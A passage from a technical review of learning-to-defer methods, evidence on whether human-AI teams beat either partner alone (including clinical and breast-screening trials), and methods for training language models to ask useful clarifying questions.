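| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Plug-in estimate | Agreement taken as accuracy | Ignoring the queue |
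|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 224 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 7,647 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 7,611 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 4,655 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 23,600 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 21,835 |

KL-PBD+ is a less cautious variant, whose safety margin at each level shrinks as experts review a larger share of its questions. It did best in all six rows, but the regret bounds above are for the standard version.

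Learning the accuracies was most valuable on the medical questions, where agreement between attempts was a weak sign of correctness. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 68%. Agreement was more informative on the mathematics questions, where a system that used the agreement rate as its estimate of accuracy beat standard KL-PBD in two of the four rows, and in three when the run was half as long. That system's regret grows in proportion to the length of the run because it never learns, whereas KL-PBD's grows more slowly.

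The last column shows the effect of treating every review as immediate. When the experts cleared each question before the next arrived, ignoring the queue made little difference. But when they had a 0.2 chance of finishing a review in each round, systems that ignored the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds on the medical questions.

### If the expert can be wrong

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, and their experiments use the answer key in place of an expert. This assumption matters because the expert's answer both replaces the model's and serves as the label for judging the model.

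Suppose the model is right 95% of the time at some level, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on about 86% of questions, so the system would estimate the model's accuracy at 86%. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error and there is no waiting, the threshold is 0.90, so the system would defer all these questions. This would add the cost of every review and double the error rate from 5% to 10%. More reviews would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The regret calculation wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it counts every deferred question as correctly answered.

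### Different benchmarks for regret

Four other online methods change what is scarce or what the expert provides. In *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), the scarce resource is again reviewers' time, this time in content moderation. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr et al., 2024) replaces the queue with a fixed total budget for consultations. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil et al., 2026), the available experts change from case to case. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) lets the system correct an expert's answer before using it.

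Their regret bounds are hard to rank because each uses a different benchmark. The table shows only how total regret grows with T, ignoring logarithmic factors except where they are the main term:

| Method | Benchmark | Growth of regret | When the system learns whether its own answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saketos and colleagues | Best policy that knows the model's accuracy and faces the same queue | log T with clear gaps, √T at worst | After a review |
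| Lykouris and Weng | Ideal plan with limited review capacity but no waiting | T | After a review |
| Reid and colleagues | Best fixed rule that knows both accuracies and meets the budget on average | √T | Whenever it answers |
| Dang and colleagues | Best fixed linear rule in hindsight | T^(2/3) | Whenever it answers |
| Montreuil and colleagues | Best expert and correction, chosen before seeing the answer | √T | After every case |

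The last column matters as much as the rates, because only the first two methods face selective feedback.

### Deciding which posts to review

In Lykouris and Weng's model, an algorithm immediately keeps or removes each post and may also send it for review. A reviewer, who they also assume is always right, can later reverse the decision. A post that is never sent for review may do harm for its whole lifetime, while a post in the queue may do harm until it is reviewed. Sending more posts for review reduces the harm from unreviewed posts but lengthens the wait.

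When the risks are known, their system multiplies a post's expected lifetime loss without review by a constant, and admits the post for review if the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant is 1/√(Kℓ) for K types and a longest lifetime of ℓ periods. For example, with one type, a lifetime of 10,000 periods and an expected loss of 1 per period, the constant is 1/100, and the system admits a post if no more than 100 are waiting.

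The benchmark treats posts and review capacity as steady flows and reviews every admitted post immediately. Within each window of w periods, it can't admit more posts than reviewers have time for. Without windows, it could count reviewers who start work long after a post has expired. The rule's average regret per period is at most of order w√(Kℓ) + K. Reviewing nothing or everything can lead to average regret proportional to ℓ, which is much larger for long-lived posts. But the rule's average regret doesn't fall towards zero as the run gets longer, because posts have to wait in real queues but not in the benchmark. Lykouris and Weng prove that even when the risks are known, some settings force an average regret proportional to √ℓ on any fixed deterministic policy.

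When the risks are unknown, favouring posts that might benefit most from review isn't enough. In one example, text posts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful, but videos have much shorter lifetimes. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers only work on text. With no reviewed videos to learn from, the system estimates the average harm of videos at zero and leaves them all up. Lykouris and Weng therefore combine this optimistic rule with selective sampling, which requests labels for posts the system is unsure how to classify.

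A good admission rule also can't make up for too few reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) considers models whose reliability drifts over time. It identifies combinations of drift and incoming work beyond which any policy that maintains safety standards will make the queue grow without limit.

### Spending a fixed budget

Reid and colleagues treat deferral as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a description of each case, picks an option and observes how well that option did. The options are the model, which is free, and a human, whose fee comes out of a total budget B. The algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of each option's performance and subtracts a penalty from the human's estimate. The penalty rises when spending is ahead of schedule and falls when it is behind. The system also learns how accurate the human is, so the human doesn't have to be perfect.

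Optimism about the model is safe here because, unlike in KL-PBD, using the model reveals how good it is.

The bound on regret is of order (V/B + 1) · d · √T, up to logarithmic and problem-dependent factors, where V is the benchmark's total reward and d is the number of features describing a case. The bound requires the budget B to be larger than about √d · T^(3/4). For d = 20 features and T = 50,000 cases, that is roughly 15,000 consultations if each uses one full unit of the budget, ignoring constants. In a simulation of this size with a budget of only 8,000, regret still grew sublinearly. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) instead applies a budget to expert queries during training.

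### Experts who come and go

Dang and colleagues' method allows for experts who join, leave or change in reliability. The system gives a linear score to each possible answer and each available expert, and usually picks the option with the highest score. At step t it chooses at random with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half, so that it keeps learning about options it would otherwise ignore. Over a million cases, it makes about 15,000 random choices. Over T cases, the number of random choices grows as T^(2/3), the same rate as the regret bound. The bound assumes that one linear rule can minimise the surrogate loss on every case.

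The rate improves to √T if one option always holds nearly all of the total score, at least 99% for a run of 10,000 cases. An expert's ideal share can never exceed one half, as with Mozannar and Sontag's loss, so the faster rate applies only when one answer is almost certainly right and the experts are nearly worthless, when there is little reason to defer.

In a test on 100,000 news articles, three simulated experts each knew two of the four topics and guessed on the others. Their specialities and availability changed during the run. The system still mostly consulted experts on topics they knew at the time, though it used a different update method from the one in the proof.

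### Correcting the expert's answer

An expert can be inaccurate but informative. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose the system's own forecast has an average squared error of 4. The expert's forecasts are 3 degrees too high, with random errors that add 1 to the squared error, so its average squared error is 10. Subtracting 3 degrees from each forecast reduces this to 1. Suppose also that consulting the expert adds a penalty of 1. The total loss is then 2 with the corrected forecast and 11 with the raw one, so consulting the expert is better than using the system's own forecast only if the expert's forecast is corrected.

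The system chooses an expert and a correction function before it sees the expert's answer. The function adjusts that answer based on how far it is from the system's own prediction. If an early version removes only 1 of the 3 degrees, the expert's forecast costs 6 and seems not worth buying. A system that stopped buying forecasts at that point would never improve the correction, even though it sees the true temperature every day.

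The algorithm of Montreuil and colleagues avoids this by calculating how much of an expert's measured error could be due to an unfinished correction. It favours requesting the expert's answer while the corrected error could still be low. It also combines a correction learned from each expert's own answers with one learned from all experts, which gives new experts a starting point. The total error from learning the corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of answers requested. Regret grows as √T · log(T + 1), provided that linear models can describe the best corrections and predict the errors of both the system and the corrected experts.

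On four test datasets, the method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven alternatives that used the experts' answers unchanged. The guarantee assumes that the true outcome becomes known after every prediction, as it does with weather.

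## Whether people and models together beat the better of the two

The methods above decide who should answer each case. Whether dividing the work is worthwhile depends on how the team compares with each member working alone. A team may do better than the person, or better than both the person and the model. The second result is called complementarity.

People who use an AI can do better than people alone but still worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an example from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they could see an AI's predictions. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so it was the best choice if only accuracy mattered.

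### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They converted 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On a test where that standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

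On average, the teams did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, or 6.4 points on such a test. They did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with an average g of −0.23, or 2.3 points. The first figure may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish results in which the AI helped people. They found no signs of publication bias in the second comparison.

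The averages conceal large differences between experiments:

| Experiments | g against the better partner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

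Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel-review researchers also tested people on bird photographs, using the same interface and an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people working with the AI were right 90% of the time.

The meta-analysis is much better evidence about advice than about deferral. In more than 95% of its systems, a person saw the AI's output as advice and then made the final decision, whereas in deferral either the person or the AI decides each case. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average effect size (g) was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the division helped.

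Most of the experiments also scored teams on a single measure, such as accuracy. A team that is slightly less accurate than the AI may still be preferable if the person prevents rare but much more harmful errors.

### Feedback and language models

People may trust an AI at the wrong times because they never find out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

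The average g for the team compared with the better partner alone was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its predictions, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right.

This evidence is tentative. Only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and their average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory, since the right answer may not be known for months, if ever.

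Newer results with language models fit the pattern seen when the AI is better than the person. José Daniel Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial of ways for clinicians and language models to collaborate, also suggests that weak collaboration may limit the benefit of strong models. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and as models improve, the AI will be the better partner on more tasks.

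### The no-free-lunch theorem

Letting the more confident of a person and a model decide each case can be less accurate than relying on either alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

Suppose a doctor and a model each estimate the probability that a patient is ill, and 40 patients fall into four groups:

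| Model's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 16 | 16 |
| 80% | 30% | 4 | 0 |
| 30% | 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 16 | 6 |

The doctor gives 20 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 16 of them are. The doctor gives the other 20 a 30% chance, and 6 of them are ill. The model's numbers are the same, so both are calibrated. Each alone would be right about 30 of the 40 patients, or 75%.

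An estimate of 30% amounts to 70% confidence that the patient is healthy, so an estimate of 80% is more confident. If the more confident party decides, the team wrongly declares all eight patients in the middle rows ill and misses the six ill patients in the last row. It is therefore right about only 26 patients, or 65%. Averaging the two estimates leads to the same decisions.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party in any population where all parties are calibrated. They prove that a reliable rule must follow the same party in every case, except when another party is completely certain.

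The proof starts with any rule that sometimes differs from a given party's answer. It constructs a population in which the rule is wrong on such a case, then adds other cases until every party is calibrated. In this population, the rule does worse than that party and no better than the others. Repeating this for each party and mixing the populations produces one in which the rule does worse than every party.

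Calibration isn't enough because it describes a party's accuracy over all cases with the same estimate. In the example, the doctor's estimate of 80% is correct on average, but none of the four patients on whom the model disagrees is ill. Even 95% confidence could be misleading in this way. But a calibrated party is always right when it is completely certain, so a team could have one party make the decisions and the other override only errors it is certain about.

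The result depends on scoring by the number of errors. If the score is instead the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, averaging the estimates never does worse than the least accurate party.

### Why fitted deferral rules escape it

The theorem concerns rules chosen without data on how the parties' errors coincide. With records of both parties' estimates and the outcomes, a designer can choose a better rule. When the model in the example estimates 80%, the doctor is correct for all 20 patients and the model for 16. When it estimates 30%, the doctor is correct for 10 of the other 20 patients and the model for 14. The system should therefore defer at 80% and keep the case at 30%, which makes it correct for 34 of the 40 patients, or 85%. The methods for training a classifier to pass cases to a human learn this kind of comparison.

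The same rule could fail at a second hospital with the same four groups of 16, 4, 4 and 16 patients, if 12, 4, 4 and 2 of them, respectively, were ill. The doctor and the model would still be calibrated, and each would still be right 75% of the time. But the rule from the first hospital would be right only 65% of the time, while following the more confident party would be right 85% of the time. The estimates are the same at both hospitals, so only outcomes can show which rule to use.

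A fitted rule doesn't contradict the theorem, because it only has to work for the people, model and cases that the data represent. The example also shows that a lot can depend on rare cases, since the doctor and the model disagree about only 8 of the 40 patients.

### Routing past cases

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues applied this idea to medical images. Their system, CoDoC, learns when to accept a model's prediction and when to leave the case to clinicians. They tested it on records from a UK breast-screening programme in which two readers examine each mammogram and further review settles disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without raising the share of cancers missed.

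*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that routes cases between radiologists and a model to use the strengths of each. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at early scarring. The routing reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92% on the test sets.

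In both systems, the model decides some cases without a clinician, which is true hand-over. But Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC's setting as hypothetical. The researchers took clinicians' existing answers and calculated what would have happened if the system had chosen between those answers and the model's. This simulation assumes that clinicians would have given the same answers if they had known that a model had passed them the case.

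### How people respond to a deferral

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model decided whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred on about 1% of them. The researchers chose 80 of the deferred photographs so that the model was correct on about half, and showed them to 198 online participants. With each photograph, participants saw the model's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both or neither.

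Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when they learned only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the message may have made people concentrate harder, because they expected a difficult photograph. Showing the prediction reduced accuracy on average. Seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so its correct predictions had less room to help.

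The participants' errors also overlapped with the model's. Without seeing its prediction, they correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs it had got right, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. Deferral helps least when errors overlap like this. Bondi and colleagues don't expect telling people that the model has deferred to help in every task, and a later study of clinicians found a less favourable effect.

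In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and instead displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

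The results below cover only the conditions whose predictions the system withheld or would have withheld:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Conditions with a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

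The rise in missed treatments was almost the same in both groups, and tiredness could account for part of it because the cases without AI always came first. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could also be due to chance. If the drop is real, a deferral rule fitted to clinicians' unaided answers would defer too often. On a case where the model is 58% likely to be right, the rule would pass the decision to a clinician based on the unaided accuracy of 62%, but the clinician would be right only 55% of the time.

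Working with AI may also change people's skills over time. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the decline. If such declines are common, a deferral rule will be based on estimates of people's accuracy that are too high, unless the designer keeps updating them.

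### A randomised trial in breast screening

A prospective trial avoids the assumption behind the simulations because clinicians make their decisions with the system in place. The largest trial of AI routing among these studies is MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also advised the radiologists on the examinations they read.

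According to Sánchez's review, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. The higher detection rate could be misleading if the system also missed more of the dangerous cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

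The rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's requirement of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't show that AI support reduced interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a correct negative result. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many detected cancers would never have caused harm.

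MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists alone. It can't establish complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the AI never took over a decision completely. The AI both routed examinations and gave advice, and the trial can't separate how much each contributed to the improvement.

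The results of a routing rule like this one also depend on the version of the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave that score to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule a second radiologist would not have seen most of those.

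Other screening programmes keep the AI's result separate from the radiologists' readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Hiding the AI's result prevents a wrong prediction from influencing the first readings, but it doesn't reduce the radiologists' initial work.

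### Estimating the effect of deferral in a working system

Running a randomised trial for every deferral system would be expensive. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, show what a designer can learn from a system's ordinary records once the right answers are known. If the records include the model's predictions on the deferred cases, the effect of deferring is the human's accuracy on those cases minus the model's. It is related to the system's overall improvement by

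system accuracy − model accuracy = share deferred × average effect on deferred cases.

Palomba and colleagues tested a system on CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs with recorded human answers. Deferring about 10% of cases raised accuracy on those cases by 26.5 percentage points, but raised overall accuracy by only about 2.7 points. On a set of galaxy images, deferring more than 30% of cases lowered accuracy. The gain can also differ between groups. When a system deferred 20% of a set of chest X-rays, accuracy on the deferred cases rose by 26 points for men, but the gain for women was smaller and could have been due to chance.

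When the model's predictions on deferred cases are unavailable, for instance because its owner won't disclose them, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just below the deferral threshold with cases just above it. Suppose the model is correct on 70% of the cases that narrowly avoid deferral, and the human is correct on 82% of those narrowly deferred. If the two groups are otherwise alike, deferring a borderline case raises its chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points. The system should then defer more often, unless the extra reviews cost more than the improvement is worth.

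In a synthetic test, the estimates correctly showed whether the system was deferring too much or too little. Deferring a borderline case lowered accuracy by 36 points when the model kept only 20% of cases, and raised it by 49 points when the model kept 60%. The effect was close to zero when the model kept between 40% and 50%, the range where the whole system was most accurate. On real data, most estimates were too imprecise to be useful, partly because few cases lie close to a threshold.

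The method assumes that accuracy would change smoothly around the threshold if not for the switch from model to human. Data can contradict this assumption but not confirm it. Palomba and colleagues also assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the result of another. This second assumption fails when deferred cases share a queue and tired or hurried reviewers make more mistakes. Their tests used human answers from existing datasets, so they didn't capture how people react to a deferral. Records from a working system would capture this.

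The equation compares the system with the model alone. Comparing the system with the human alone requires human answers on the cases the model kept, which ordinary records don't include. The threshold method estimates the difference between the system and the human only for borderline cases. The designer could measure it across all the kept cases by also sending a random sample of them to people, without telling those people that the model had already answered.

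## Training language models to ask clarifying questions

When a model lacks only one fact, it can ask a clarifying question instead of deferring the whole decision. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model working from a prompt alone asked for more context, learned nothing from the reply, and gave a wrong figure. A model trained to clarify asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

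### Why models guess

Standard training favours answering over asking. Developers commonly fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of replies that people rate highly. Raters usually judge one reply at a time, before a clarifying question can lead to a better answer. If a rater gave one point for a correct answer and none for an error or a question, a model with a 70% chance of guessing right would earn 0.7 points on average by guessing and nothing by asking. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) cites evidence that models ask fewer follow-up questions after this kind of training.

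Prompting doesn't reliably get models to ask clarifying questions when they should. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables in which about 16% of the queries are ambiguous. The model never asked for clarification when prompted to answer directly, and always did when prompted to ask first. When it could choose, it asked about 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of the clear ones. Fine-tuning on about 1,300 example conversations improved its answers, but the fine-tuned model never asked for clarification.

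### What a question is worth

In the earlier LookOut example, asking had a fixed value. In general, the value depends on what the agent would do with the answer:

value of a question = expected loss of acting now − expected loss after the answer − cost of asking.

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Acting on the wrong one causes a loss of 10, and asking a question causes a loss of 1. An agent that acts without asking should choose the likelier reading, for an expected loss of 3. If the user's answer would show which reading is right, asking reduces the expected loss from misreading to 0, so the question has a net value of 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. If a mistake causes a loss of only 2, the net value is 0.6 − 0 − 1 = −0.4, and the agent should act without asking.

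The user may also misunderstand the question. If replies point to the right reading 90% of the time, the expected loss after asking is still 1, and the value of asking falls from 2 to 1. If replies are right only 70% of the time, they are no more reliable than the agent's first guess, so the expected loss from a wrong reading stays at 3 and asking only adds to the total.

A question can give an agent information without improving its decision. Suppose one possible answer would raise the probability of the likelier reading from 0.7 to 0.85, the other would lower it to 0.55, and both answers are equally likely. The agent would act on the same reading after either answer, so its expected loss is the average of 1.5 and 4.5, which is 3, the same as without asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different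 times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive does help.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, make the same comparison but measure benefit instead of loss and leave out the penalty for asking. They note that a question with little immediate value may still be worth asking if its answer makes a later question useful. The formula applies only if the agent makes the best use of the reply. An agent that ignored replies would lose 3 in the example whether it asked or not.

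### Asking as a partially observed decision problem

In a conversation, the agent repeatedly chooses between asking another question and starting work. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the current state. The state consists of the task the user wants, how much of it the user has worked out or expressed, and the conversation. The agent sees only the conversation. At each turn, it sends a message and either continues the conversation or commits to a task. Answering a question may change how the user thinks about the task.

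An ideal agent would assign a probability to every possible task, update these probabilities after each reply, and compare the value of committing with the value of asking each possible question. This is impractical when tasks, questions and replies can be any text, so researchers train models to approximate this process.

Dai and colleagues separate understanding a task from carrying it out. After each turn, they have the model rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate thread, so that the list doesn't reveal anything in the conversation. They tested 14 models with simulated users who began with vague requests, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from a user who wanted a toy digger. When the models committed to a task, they had ranked the right one first in an average of 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. Random guessing would be right about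 7% of the time. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have since been superseded, and they ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

GPT-5.4 usually committed to a product after one or two turns. Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns but identified the right product in only 16% of the shopping tasks, so longer conversations alone aren't enough. In a smaller test with five products and more concrete requests, people playing the assistant picked the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. With only 50 human sessions, that gap could be due to chance. But when the models chose after reading the people's conversations, their median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, so they could interpret good answers but didn't ask the questions that produced them.

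### Rewarding questions that make the right answer likelier

STaR-GATE (2024) was an early method for training models to ask clarifying questions. Andukuri and colleagues invented user profiles and paired them with everyday requests. Given both the profile and the request, GPT-4 wrote an ideal response. A smaller model then held ten conversations about each request with a simulated user who had the profile. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal response most probable under the original version of the smaller model, and fine-tuned on it. After two rounds, the trained model's responses beat the original's on 72% of tasks.

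A model trained only on good questions may lose the ability to answer and keep asking questions instead. Andukuri and colleagues therefore added the model's own final responses to the training conversations. When they used GPT-4's ideal responses instead, the model learned to make things up, probably because those responses contained details from the profile that were never mentioned in the conversation.

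Action-based contrastive self-training, another method from 2024, learns from pairs of replies to the same request, in which one reply takes the better action, such as asking a question instead of answering. Li and colleagues point out that neither this method nor STaR-GATE measures how much each question contributed. STaR-GATE selects whole successful conversations for training, so the model also learns to imitate any useless questions in them.

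Later methods give each question its own reward. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate model, a clarifier, to assist an agent that handles simulated customer-service tasks. After the agent uses a tool, the clarifier can put a question to the user. Its reward is the shift in its belief about the user's true goal, or

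average log-probability of the goal's text after the reply − the same average before the question.

If the average probability per token, or word fragment, rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. Not asking gives a reward of 0, so training favors asking only when the reply is likely to help.

With a clarifier trained this way, the agent completed 17.8% of tasks on average, compared with 15.4% without one. An untrained clarifier asked about three times as often and lowered the rate to 14.9%. Deng and colleagues also trained a clarifier on another model's ratings of its questions. It did just as well on retail tasks, which were in its training data, but on unfamiliar airline tasks the agent's success rate fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, a difference of about three tasks out of only 50. Across five different agents, the belief-shift method improved success by 3.7%.

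CIGAsk, Li and colleagues' method, compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, keeping the question in both cases. So a question can't earn a reward just because its wording hints at the answer. If the correct answer's probability is 10% without the reply and 40% with it, the information gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. A frozen copy of the model calculates these probabilities. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained instead, the standard for judging questions shifted as the model changed, and the model's answers became much worse.

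Information gain can reward only the questions a model asks, so a model that never asks gets no signal to start. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus based on whether annotators labelled the query as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query, and gets nothing extra for answering one directly. The table shows results on PACIFIC, where the answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer:

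| Rewards added to answer accuracy | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, and information gain improved the answers it gave after asking. Each row is a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable. The model still asked many needless questions. If 16 of every 100 queries are ambiguous, it would ask for clarification on 14 of those and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its questions would be about clear queries.

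### Rewarding better results

Rewards for information can favour questions like the one about the airline, which reveal something about the user but don't change the outcome. CLEAT instead estimates how much a question adds to the final result. It runs the agent several times after asking the question and several times without requiring it, all from the same point in the conversation and with the same hidden goal. The difference in average results is the question's value.

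For example, the agent might book a suitable flight in three out of four runs after asking about the arrival deadline, and in one out of four otherwise. The question would then be worth 0.5. If the agent would have asked about the deadline anyway, both sets of runs would do equally well and the extra value would be zero.

Running every conversation several times would be impossible in ordinary use, so Huang and colleagues train a small model, the controller, to predict each question's value. After training, the system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is positive. The agent and the controller learn together because a question becomes more valuable as the agent gets better at using replies, and less valuable as it gets better at managing without them. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage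 points.

Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT with Qwen3-4B in ten settings from four benchmarks, using simulated users. It had the highest average score in all ten, although some leads were small. On IN3, which tests whether a model asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones, CLEAT judged correctly 84.0% of the time. The next best method, fine-tuning on demonstrations, scored 77.5%. CLEAT uses question value to choose which questions to try in training. Using information gain instead lowered scores in all six settings where the researchers compared the two. In two of these, it was worse than using no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

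Recognising that information is missing is easier than obtaining all of it. On AskMind, a set of questions with missing information, the CLEAT agent answered 48.4% of the questions correctly but obtained every missing detail for only 34.9%. It must have guessed some of the missing details correctly or not needed them.

### Rewarding questions that users can answer

Running an agent to completion takes a lot of computation when a single attempt has many steps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore reward properties of the questions themselves. Their model, CLARITI, asks questions about software bug reports before a separate agent tries to fix the bug. To learn which missing details mattered most, they first removed information from 700 reports, which cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error, such as the message the program displayed, was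 most strongly associated with success, followed by details of how to implement the fix, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank them firmly.

The researchers also compared questions that users could answer with ones they couldn't. A user can usually share an error log or a version number, but probably doesn't know the order in which internal components run. As the number of questions grew, the share that users could answer fell and the agent's success levelled off.

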